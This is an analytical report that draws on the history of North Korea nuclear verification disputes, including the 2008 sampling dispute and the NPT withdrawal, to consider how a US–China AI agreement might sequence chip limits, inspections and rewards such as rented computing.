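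In October, the Six-Party Talks' *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) set out the second phase. By 31 December North Korea would disable three plants at Yongbyon and provide "a complete and correct declaration of all its nuclear programs". It would receive fuel oil or other aid worth a million tons of oil in total, and the United States would fulfil its promises on sanctions "in parallel with" North Korea's actions. The negotiators left dismantling the plants and giving up the weapons to a third phase, which they had yet to negotiate.

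Disabling a plant meant removing or damaging enough parts that restarting it would take about a year. The slowest of the eleven agreed steps was unloading 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. According to *The Torturous Dilemma*, Kim's history of the 2008 talks, operators began at 80 rods a day, but North Korea complained about late fuel aid and cut the rate to 30 in February 2008 and to 15 in November. Unloading all the rods would take 100 days at the first rate and almost a year and a half at the last. This was a crude but workable form of action for action, because North Korea could respond to late aid by slowing its own work without breaking the agreement.

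The declaration was harder to trade this way because its value depended on whether it was true, and neither text of 2007 included a way to check it. The February text provided for IAEA monitoring of the shutdown. But *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (Niksch, 2008), a report for the US Congress, found no system for verifying the agreements in either text, and no evidence of one in the deal that followed in April 2008.

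### Eighteen thousand pages

North Korea missed the deadline for its declaration. Its foreign ministry said on 4 January 2008, in a statement reproduced in Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2008*, that it had told the Americans the previous November what the declaration would contain. That version listed about 30 kilograms of plutonium, but the United States also wanted an account of uranium enrichment and of North Korea's apparent help with a reactor in Syria that Israel had bombed in September 2007.

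In April the chief negotiators, Christopher Hill for the United States and Kim Kye Gwan for North Korea, met in Singapore and found a way round the problem. North Korea would formally declare only its plutonium programme. In a separate confidential paper, it would "acknowledge" American concerns about uranium and Syria without admitting anything.

On 8 May North Korea handed over more than 18,000 pages of records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation* describes daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986. According to Kim's history, the records reportedly covered three main reprocessing campaigns, in 1990, 2003 and 2005. The first date matched North Korea's 1992 declaration, which the IAEA's samples had contradicted, so the records revived the old dispute.

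The formal declaration followed on 26 June. It ran to about 60 pages, and neither side published it. Most reports put the declared plutonium at 37 or 38 kilograms, though one said 30.8. US estimates ranged from about 35 to 60 kilograms. If the highest estimate was right, some 22 kilograms were missing, enough for three weapons. The declaration reportedly left out how many weapons North Korea had and where it made and stored them. Crail's *North Korea Delivers Nuclear Declaration* reports that Hill had said two days earlier that the weapons would be left to "a subsequent phase". The declaration fell well short of the October promise to declare all nuclear programmes, but Hill had accepted the format in advance, so Washington was in a poor position to complain.

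### Who changed the order?

President Bush responded the same day by lifting the Trading with the Enemy Act sanctions and giving Congress the required 45 days' notice that he meant to take North Korea off the terrorism list. The next day North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. The United States paid $2.5 million towards the cost.

According to Niksch, the White House had also set the condition that it would complete the delisting only after the six parties had agreed on an acceptable verification protocol (detailed rules for inspections) and verification had begun. In a speech on 18 June, which Sigal quotes, Rice had explained that Washington had decided to "move up issues that were to be taken up in phase three", including verification, into phase two.

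North Korea's case rests on the October text, which did not make delisting depend on a protocol. North Korea had delivered a declaration in a form that Hill had negotiated and had completed most of the disablement. In August it called the US refusal to delist it an "outright violation". Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control analyst quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Deal or No Deal* (2008), largely agreed, writing that Washington wanted two concessions for the same reward, the disabling of North Korea's plants and its acceptance of intrusive inspections.

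The Americans had arguments too. A promise of a "complete and correct" declaration means little if nobody can test it, and North Korea's declaration was six months late and had large gaps. The October text gave no date for the delisting. Crail reports in *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks* that the State Department considered the 45 days a minimum, not a deadline. Hill also said he wanted only to settle the rules at this stage and do the checking later, which was a smaller change than Rice's speech suggested.

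North Korea was right about the text, and Rice more or less said so. The American demand was still sensible, because the delisting was one of the few rewards Washington had left to give. But the demand should have been part of the October 2007 agreement, when North Korea could have asked for something in return. Accounts differ on why it came so late. Sigal blames pressure from Japan and from a new conservative government in South Korea, while Kim's history gives more weight to hardliners in Washington who overruled Hill.

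### From July to November

The six governments did agree on some verification measures that summer. The Six-Party Talks' *Press Communique of the Heads of Delegation Meeting of the Sixth Round* (2008), dated 12 July, lists visits to facilities, review of documents and interviews with technical staff. It allows other measures if "unanimously agreed", which gave North Korea a veto over everything not on the list.

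The United States then presented a four-page draft protocol that went much further. According to leaked details in Disarmament Diplomacy, it would have given inspectors access to "any site, facility or location" they considered relevant, including military ones, and the right to remove samples. China and Russia had warned that this was too much. North Korea said the Americans were mistaken if they thought they could search the country like a house, and compared the proposal to the special inspection the IAEA requested in 1993.

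When 11 August passed without the United States taking North Korea off its terrorism list, North Korea stopped the disablement work. In September it had the IAEA remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant. Hill took a softer draft to Pyongyang for talks from 1 to 3 October and left with what he considered a deal. On 11 October the United States took North Korea off the list, and North Korea resumed the disablement work.

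The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008), a one-page fact sheet issued the same day, says that North Korea had agreed to "scientific procedures, including sampling and forensic activities". It also says that inspectors could visit all declared facilities and, "based on mutual consent", undeclared sites. On 12 November, North Korea denied that it had agreed to sampling. Crail's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* reports that North Korea's statement limited inspectors to visiting sites, reviewing documents and conducting interviews. CBS News adds that the statement restricted them to Yongbyon and allowed inspections only after all the promised energy aid had arrived.

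| Text, all 2008 | Where inspectors could go | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Six-party communiqué, July | "Facilities", not named | Not mentioned; any addition needs all six governments |
| US draft protocol, July | Any relevant site, including military ones | Yes, with removal from the site |
| US account of the Pyongyang deal, October | Declared sites; undeclared ones by mutual consent | Yes, with removal from the country |
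| North Korean statement, November | Yongbyon only | Denied |
| Chinese draft, December | Not made public | The word avoided, in favour of "scientific verification procedures" |

### What was written and what was only said

The fact sheet gave careful readers a reason for caution, because it said that the terms were in a joint document "and certain other understandings". In the U.S. State Department's *Briefing on North Korea With Special Envoy for the Six-Party Talks* (2008), officials insisted that they had obtained every element of verification they had sought. Paula DeSutter, who ran the department's verification bureau, said that the North Koreans had "agreed to the removal of samples". When a reporter asked to see the agreement, Sung Kim, who had negotiated much of it, refused, saying that the six parties had to adopt it first.

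Neither government published the document that autumn, but later remarks indicate fairly well what it contained. In a December interview, Rice seemed to imply that interviews, questions at facilities and access to records were in writing, which matches North Korea's list. The Korea Times (2008) repeated a US official's statement that there was no written, audio or video evidence of a commitment on sampling. The Spokesman-Review's *Nuke talks with N. Korea hit roadblock* reported that by December officials acknowledged that most of the terms announced in October had been verbal. The promise of sampling was therefore almost certainly not in writing, but it is less clear whether the clause on undeclared sites was.

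North Korean negotiators probably did say something about samples. American officials described the promise in detail and kept to their account, and Crail points out that the November denial dealt specifically with the written agreement. Hill may also have thought Kim Kye Gwan was agreeing to immediate sampling when Kim meant sampling in the third phase, for a further reward. On 14 November a North Korean official described the written terms as covering verification "at the phase of disablement", which left room for sampling later. Either way, the United States had already delisted North Korea and could no longer offer to do so in return for a signature.

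Critics also attacked the words "mutual consent". The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea Nuclear Verification* asked why officials claimed to have got everything they wanted when they clearly had not. DeSutter replied that inspectors always depend on their hosts for transport and escorts, so a right to go anywhere at any time gives a false sense of security. That is true in practice, but the wording still matters because under a mutual consent rule a host can refuse access without violating the agreement. When North Korea refused the special inspection in 1993, by contrast, the IAEA Board could find it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

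### What samples could reveal

Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, said that an accurate figure for North Korea's plutonium would require access to the waste, for its isotopes, and to the processing equipment, to see how much plutonium had stuck inside. The calculation is

plutonium separated = plutonium in the dissolved fuel − plutonium lost in waste and equipment

Suppose the fuel held 42 kilograms of plutonium. Operators who recovered 98 percent of it would have about 41 kilograms, but if they reported recovering only 90 percent, they would declare about 38. They could therefore hide more than 3 kilograms, over half of what a weapon needs. Their records would still balance, but measurements of the waste would expose the false figure for losses.

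The reactor's graphite would be even more informative. Operators replace the fuel every few years, but the graphite blocks stay in the core, and neutrons slowly change the trace elements in them. From small samples, a laboratory can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made over its whole life. If the total exceeded what the declared fuel could have held, the operators must have irradiated undeclared fuel. Such a test could have settled the argument about 1989 without digging up a waste store. DeSutter said the analysis was too technical to do on site, which is why the Americans wanted to take samples home.

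North Korea had learned how much samples could reveal from the swipes taken in 1992 and from the uranium traces on the tubing and records it had handed over. Giving up a sample was also irreversible, unlike most of the other steps. North Korea could replace parts and restart a reactor, and the United States could put North Korea back on the terrorism list, as it did in 2017. But once a foreign laboratory had dated a batch of plutonium, North Korea could no longer bargain over that information.

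A government in this position might refuse sampling because it has something to hide, or because it wants to trade permission later for larger concessions. Gary Samore, a former White House official quoted by Crail, expected North Korea to allow sampling in the end "if the price is right". Barack Obama had just won the US election and would take office in January, so North Korea could reasonably hope for a better offer. We can't tell from its refusal which explanation was right.

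### The collapse

The six delegations met in Beijing from 8 to 11 December, and China tried to draft a text that all of them could sign. Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* reports that China's drafts avoided "sampling" and used "scientific verification procedures" and "international standards" instead. Hill said most delegations could work with these terms, but North Korea could not. The vaguer wording was unlikely to help, because North Korea had already denounced "international standard" in August as another name for special inspection.

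Japan, South Korea and the United States tried to make energy aid depend on a verification agreement. The closing statement instead tied the aid to disablement, as before. The State Department then said there was a common understanding that fuel shipments would stop anyway. Russia's envoy said he was surprised, and both Russia and China said they would complete their deliveries. The United States had just finished delivering its 200,000 tons, so it had none left to withhold. Japan, which wanted answers about citizens North Korea had abducted, had never sent its share. By the new year, North Korea had received about 60 percent of the promised aid and completed eight of the eleven disablement steps.

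North Korea expelled the inspectors four months after the dispute over aid, and the immediate trigger was a rocket launch. Sigal's account moves directly from the dispute to the expulsion. On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket that it said carried a satellite, and the Security Council condemned the launch on 13 April. The next day North Korea declared that it would never return to the talks, ended its cooperation with the IAEA and told the inspectors to leave. They were gone by 16 April, and on 25 May North Korea tested a second nuclear weapon. The dispute over aid does not explain the timing, but it had left North Korea with less to lose by walking out.

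Unloading the reactor as part of the disablement work made it harder to restart, but also put the spent fuel in a pond next to a reprocessing plant. The United States had said the fuel should not stay in the country, since North Korea had reprocessed the previous load after the 1994 agreement collapsed. The six governments never agreed on who would remove it. North Korea said it finished reprocessing the fuel in August 2009, which would have given it enough plutonium for one or two more weapons.

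### Leap Day, 2012

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea announced a smaller deal in separate statements. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and let the IAEA monitor the halt in enrichment. The United States would provide 240,000 tons of food aid.

Neither statement mentioned satellites. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit uses much the same technology as a long-range missile, and the Security Council had banned North Korea from launching either. American officials said they had warned the North Koreans during the talks that a satellite launch would end the deal. Sixteen days after the announcement, North Korea said it would launch a satellite. The rocket broke up soon after take-off on 13 April. The United States cancelled the food aid, and the inspectors never went.

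As in 2008, the Americans had relied on a spoken statement to cover a gap in the text. This time they evidently knew about the gap, because they had raised it. They may have feared that North Korea would reject a text that mentioned satellites. If it had, they would have learned in February that there was no deal. Because the deal collapsed before the food or the inspectors had arrived, both sides lost much less than they had in the 2009 collapse.

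### Hanoi, 2019

Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un signed a short statement in Singapore in June 2018 that contained no timetable. When they met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon. Trump said afterwards that North Korea wanted all sanctions lifted in return. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said his country had asked for relief only from the parts that affected civilians in five of the eleven UN resolutions. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because those five resolutions, passed in 2016 and 2017, were responsible for most of the economic pressure and included the bans on exporting coal, seafood and textiles.

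Yongbyon was North Korea's largest known nuclear site, but not the only one. Trump said the Americans had raised others, including a second enrichment plant, and that the North Koreans seemed surprised. Researchers had publicly identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson the year before. If Trump had accepted the offer, the United States would have given up most of its leverage while North Korea kept its weapons and at least one way to make more. Restoring the sanctions would have required a new Security Council vote, which China or Russia could veto. North Korea faced a similar risk, since it could not quickly rebuild Yongbyon if the promised relief never came or a later president reversed it.

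In 2008 the two sides had argued over when North Korea would accept a particular kind of inspection. The leaders who met at Hanoi in 2019 didn't reach the question of inspection rules, because they disagreed about how much each side should give up in the first exchange. North Korea wanted to trade away its programme in stages, while Trump wanted a commitment to give up all of it before he lifted the main sanctions. Their negotiators met again in Stockholm that October, but the talks ended after a day, and the North Korean envoy complained that the Americans had arrived empty-handed.

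## In what order could an AI agreement exchange limits, inspections and rewards?

At Hanoi in 2019, both leaders risked giving up something they could not easily get back. An AI agreement between the United States and China would carry the same risk. Some of the things the two countries might trade are permanent once delivered, while others can be stopped at any time. A safe order for the exchange depends largely on this difference.

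### What each side could trade

| What a party offers | What it can stop later | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| A chip census, listing its AI chips and where they are | Updates to the list | Locations it has already disclosed |
| Inspections | Further visits and data | What inspectors have learned |
| A limit on training | The limit itself | Development time it has lost |
| Relief from export controls | Licences for future sales | Chips it has delivered |
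| Rented computing | Access, almost at once | Models the customer has trained and downloaded |
| Access to its AI models | Use over the internet | Copies of the parameters |

One shipment of 100,000 H200 chips could perform three training runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days, even after the agreement had collapsed. A chip reward large enough to interest China would therefore also let it break a training limit, unless the chips came with monitoring. Harack and colleagues list chip sharing among the agreements states could verify today, but only if the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse.

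A census is risky for the state that provides it, because a rival could use the list to choose targets for sabotage. The state could reduce that risk by handing over a separate hash for each site, with random digits included in the hashed entry so that nobody can find the location by hashing every possible address. Inspectors would pick a few hashes at random, and the state would reveal only those entries. The state would disclose its sites a few at a time, but it could not change its declaration without detection.

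### A four-step illustration

Suppose a hypothetical agreement has four steps. In each step, a supplier delivers something the receiver values at 5, and the receiver then gives up something it values at 3. The receiver gains 2 from each completed step, or 8 from the whole agreement, and the supplier also gains if the receiver keeps its promises. But the receiver could take a delivery and then stop cooperating.

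| Receiver stops after the delivery in | Receiver's total | Compared with completing the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Step one | 5 | 3 less |
| Step two | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 less |
| Step three | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 more |
| Step four | 6 + 5 = 11 | 3 more |

If the receiver stops at step three, it saves 3 and loses only the 2 it would have gained from completing step four. It therefore has a reason to stop there, but it would do even better to wait for the last delivery and then stop. A supplier that foresees this will not make the last delivery. Step three then becomes the final step, where the receiver saves 3 and gives up nothing by stopping, so the supplier withholds that delivery too. The same reasoning applies to step two and then step one, so the agreement never starts.

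The agreement could also include a benefit worth 4 that begins after step four and continues only while the receiver complies. If the receiver stopped at step four, it would save 3 but lose 4. If it stopped at step three, it would lose 6, which is the continuing benefit plus the gain from step four. The receiver would then have no reason to stop at any step, so the supplier could safely begin.

Governments rarely know how many steps lie ahead, so real agreements don't unravel this neatly. Smaller steps also reduce what a supplier can lose at any one time, as they did when North Korea matched the pace of unloading its fuel rods to the oil deliveries it received. But there is still a last step, after which the receiver needs some reason to keep complying.

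The value of a continuing benefit depends on how long the receiver expects it to last. If it is worth 1 a year, and each year's delivery arrives with probability p provided the previous one did, then

expected total = p + p² + p³ + … = p ÷ (1 − p)

An 80 percent chance each year gives a total of 4, enough to keep the receiver in the agreement, but a 70 percent chance gives about 2.3, which is not. China has reason to doubt American promises about chips, since Washington restricted sales in 2022, loosened the rules in late 2025 and tightened them again in November 2026.

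The supplier may also be tempted to break the agreement, because once the receiver has made a concession it can't reverse, the supplier can stop providing the benefit and keep what it gained. It would be safer for both sides to make continuing deliveries, such as new chips in exchange for fresh inspection data. Either side could then respond to a broken promise by stopping its own deliveries.

### Would China want the chips?

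A continuing chip supply seems a natural reward, but the evidence on whether China wants it is mixed. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reported orders from Chinese companies for more than 2 million H200s, roughly equal to all the AI compute that Epoch AI estimates China had at the end of 2025. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not want the chips it could now buy. IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026) reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that China had not accepted President Trump's offer of advanced chips. The evidence is probably mixed because Chinese companies want the best chips available, while their government wants them to buy Chinese ones. The government's view matters more because it would be the one signing an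 AI agreement.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, helps to estimate what relief from controls would be worth. It compares strict enforcement with a deal in which Chinese companies rent American computing through large US cloud companies. For each, it projects how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

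| China's own chip production | US lead with the rental deal | US lead with strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production disappoints, the deal would give Chinese companies about 3.4 times as much compute, relative to the United States, as they would have under strict controls. If production goes well, it would give them only about 1.7 times as much. The reward loses value as China's factories improve, so the United States has a reason to trade early and China has a reason to wait.

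One way to preserve the reward's value is to keep improving it. AI Frontiers proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, while maintaining a fixed American lead in compute. The chips would then remain useful to China without letting it catch up. But *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade if China refuses a mutual deal. Continued trade would benefit China far more than chips would, but the threat could backfire, as financial pressure on North Korea did in 2005 when it stopped the talks it was supposed to help.

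Rented computing has advantages over chips and trade threats. The supplier can see which customer is using the machines and can cut off access without recovering any equipment. China might refuse to depend on rented computing for that reason.

### What Washington and Beijing have offered so far

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the new dialogue would meet by November. Trump and Xi also agreed on what to call the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House announced several trade deals along with the channel for reporting AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) lists Chinese purchases of American coal and lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

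That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed slowing AI development by placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating limits among democracies, and then seeking global coordination with attention to verification. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order. But he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay.

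In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should seek coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Under this approach, China would gain some safety if American companies also slowed down, but it would get no additional chips, and a slowdown on both sides would leave it behind the United States.

The US government tightened its controls a few days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, and its new rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" in response, as a deadline for a minerals deal approached. China's objection suggests that it values access to American computing more than its lack of interest in the H200 chip implies, although it might have objected to any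 new restriction.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum safety rules for AI and on keeping a trade truce that was due to expire in January. The BigGo report is thin evidence for an agreement on safety rules, and it did not define the superintelligence that Trump said he and Xi had discussed. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Nine days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how their understanding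 on military AI would work.

Four days after the summit, the United States added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist. Rhodium Group expects Washington to keep wavering between trading access to computing power and enforcing controls, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. As of early December, neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly offered to exchange looser chip controls for limits on AI development. The two governments bargain over chips alongside tariffs and minerals, and discuss AI safety separately.

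### Verification first, limits first or small steps

One proposal is to develop ways to verify limits before agreeing on them. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

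Some of this work could start with existing equipment. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They all inspected the code, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another. The method relies on security features in current chips that a determined great power might defeat, so Harack recommends starting with this method and building a stronger system over a few years.

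Verification research is a low-risk place to begin, because a government that takes part doesn't have to limit anything or disclose a secret site. The drawback is the delay. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, then after five years

10^26 ÷ 6^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 operations

would be enough to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today. About four H100 chips could do that in 100 days. Progress may slow long before then, but a system designed for data centres would be little help in finding four chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends developing several designs at once, so that negotiators do not depend on a single plan.

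The limit could also come first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research. The coalition would rely on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. Methods for checking use are immature, so a coalition that imposed a limit soon would have to rely mainly on counting chips.

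Some Cold War agreements limited weapons before inspectors could visit them. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union checked their 1972 limits on missile launchers and missile defences using only national technical means, such as satellites. On-site inspections came with a treaty in 1987. The early limits suited satellites because launchers are large and fixed. An AI agreement might similarly freeze construction of the largest data centres first and give inspectors access to smaller ones later.

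Starting a limit early is more useful while technology is changing quickly, but a fixed threshold soon becomes too loose. The agreement could lower the threshold automatically each year unless both governments decided otherwise. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade the other, and could not get one by prolonging the talks. The promised monitoring might also never arrive, as happened with the inspections postponed in 1994.

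Small reciprocal steps reduce that danger because each side can withhold its next delivery. At a workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, 25 diplomats and other officials negotiated an imaginary nuclear treaty, and most came to favour starting with simple accounting. Regular steps also let negotiators revise thresholds. But if four steps take six months each, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 36 before they finish. The value of what the parties are trading may also change, because old chips become less useful and a forbidden training run may become more tempting.

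The best order is probably a mixture. Both governments could begin by freezing very large new sites and sharing hashes of their chip censuses, which would reveal little. They could then open a few sites to inspectors in return for instalments of rented computing, and develop better monitoring while those exchanges continued. Chips that a state could keep would come later, with monitoring built in. China might still find the first reward too small, and the United States might not want to offer even that.

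Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all of these orders. They expect China to accept the benefits, ignore the restrictions and use the delay to catch up, so they want the United States to deny China chips and computing and develop AI as quickly as possible. This is a strong argument against delivering chips before inspections begin, but a weaker one against offering access that the supplier can end the first time China refuses an inspection, especially if that access is worth more to China than the secret work it would have to give up. They also assert that computing capacity does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet their policy requires the United States to track chips and cloud customers.

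### What to write down before rewards flow

In 2008 the United States removed North Korea from its terrorism list without getting a written promise to allow sampling. The State Department's summary of the supposed deal filled one page. The inspection protocol for START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was 74 pages long.

An AI agreement would have to specify what inspectors may take or test, such as hashes of network traffic, saved pieces of a model, or a declared calculation that they can rerun. It would also have to specify who chooses the samples, where they are analyzed and how long the owner must keep the files. Otherwise, an owner could give inspectors a guided tour and claim to have allowed verification.

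Rules for undeclared sites would need to specify the number of visits each year, the maximum notice period in hours and what counts as a refusal. Under the American summary of the 2008 deal, each visit depended on the host's consent, and an AI agreement should not repeat that condition. The rules should also cover computing that a party rents in another country.

Each delivery needs a date, a complete list of conditions, and a rule for what happens if the other side is late. If the United States wanted a data-centre visit before it restored access to rented computing, the agreement would have to list that visit as a condition. The United States could not add it after the other side had done its part. Negotiators should agree on the wording in both languages and keep an accurate record of what each side said. Mayhew and colleagues warn that the same word can mean different things to different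 people.

An AI agreement also needs a way to settle disputes. The commission of the two parties set up under the 1987 missile treaty could not resolve their accusations, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should bring complaints to such commissions early and, where possible, in private, before public accusations harden their positions. An AI agreement could add a neutral technical panel with a deadline for deciding what the evidence shows. Both sides would have to agree on the panel's members before the first dispute, because afterwards each side would object to anyone likely to rule against it.

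Demanding all this at the start could prevent any agreement. In the talks that led to the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. If either had insisted on solving the inspection problem first, those tests might have continued. Similarly, if the October 2007 agreement had included sampling, North Korea might have rejected it and would then have had no reason to disable its plants at Yongbyon.

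Mayhew and colleagues consider an achievable narrow agreement more valuable than a comprehensive one that nobody will sign. They think deliberately vague wording can be useful, but mainly on side issues, because it can cause trouble later. How much detail an AI agreement needs at each stage therefore depends on what the parties are about to hand over. They could open an incident channel or start joint research under a short text and negotiate inspections later. The rules for an exchange should be complete and in writing before the United States delivers chips it cannot recover or China reveals where its own chips are.

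## What happens when a state leaves the agreement?

Written rules bind a state only while it accepts them. The NPT lets any member leave. North Korea, the only member that has ever announced its withdrawal, went on to build the nuclear weapons the treaty had forbidden. A state that left an AI agreement might be able to train a forbidden model within weeks.

### Three months' notice

Article X of the NPT gives each member the right to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The withdrawing state must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) points out that the departing state judges its own reasons. International law may require good faith, but the treaty names nobody to decide whether a state has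 acted in good faith.

The history of the withdrawal clause supports a larger role for the Security Council. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that American and Soviet drafters took most of the wording from the 1963 test ban treaty, then added the duties to notify the Council and give it reasons. Brazil complained that this limited the right to leave, and the Soviet delegate agreed. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay or forbid a withdrawal that threatens peace. That is a fair reading, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision to do so.

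North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, replied the same day that inspections had to continue until the withdrawal took effect. Four days later, the IAEA reported, North Korea answered that it "cannot receive the Agency inspection teams". Diplomats had the three-month notice period to negotiate, but inspections did not continue throughout it. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

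On 10 January 2003, just after cutting the seals at Yongbyon, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next day. It argued that one day's notice was enough because it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. In its letter to the other members, it said that it had "no intention of making nuclear weapons" (du Preez and Potter, 2003, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*).

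### Did North Korea leave, and what did it owe?

The Acronym Institute recorded Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, as saying that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months. Du Preez and Potter found that most governments expected North Korea's membership to end on 10 April 2003. Kirgis was less sure, because the withdrawal clause words the notice as a promise. A state that gives too little notice may therefore break the treaty and still leave it. VOA reported that when the three months ended, Japan said it still considered North Korea bound by the treaty. In 2009 the Security Council demanded that North Korea "immediately retract its announcement of withdrawal", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* still gives the treaty 191 members in 2026, which is correct only if North Korea is included.

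Whether North Korea validly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty matters legally because its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it is a party to the treaty. If the withdrawal was valid, the inspectors' rights under that agreement ended too. In practice, even governments that considered North Korea still bound could not get inspectors in.

Governments also disagreed about what a departing state should do with material and equipment it acquired as a member. In 2004 France proposed that the state should return what other countries had supplied and remain responsible for earlier violations. Germany wanted the equipment and know-how to stay under safeguards permanently, and wanted to deny the right to leave to any state already breaking the rules. Bunn and Rhinelander note that the French plan might have recovered little from North Korea. Soviet nuclear help had begun before North Korea joined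 the treaty, its reactor copied a published British design, and the uranium probably came from its own mines.

The Security Council adopted a weaker version in resolution 1887 of 2009, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. The resolution affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. But it only "encourages" suppliers to write a right of return into their contracts and "urges" them to require safeguards that outlast the agreement. A supplier that leaves out the right of return has no claim to its equipment later.

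### What the Security Council did

In 1993 most Security Council members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty. China objected, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. The IAEA Board referred the case to the Council again on 12 February 2003. The Council met on 9 April, the day before North Korea's withdrawal notice expired by the usual count, and expressed "concern". China and Russia opposed stronger action, the Iraq war had divided the Council, and North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

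The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. It added to them after later tests, most heavily in 2016 and 2017, when it banned major exports and then the employment of North Koreans abroad. The resolutions also ordered North Korea to abandon its weapons and, the IAEA notes, to give inspectors more access than its safeguards agreement required, but North Korea did neither.

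In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed a resolution that would have tightened the sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated violations since 2009, and the panel closed that spring, though the sanctions remained in force. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which published its first report seven months after its launch (유, 2025, *다국적 제재 모니터링팀(MSMT), 출범 7개월 만에 첫 대북 보고서 발표*). The team can investigate and publish, but it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

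Those two countries host most of the workers the team is looking for. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. These estimates are rough and rely partly on the participating governments' own information, but the Council had told every country to send the workers home by 2019, so even the low figures would mean a large breach. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that, according to a South Korean human rights group, banned coal and mineral exports have also recovered without UN oversight.

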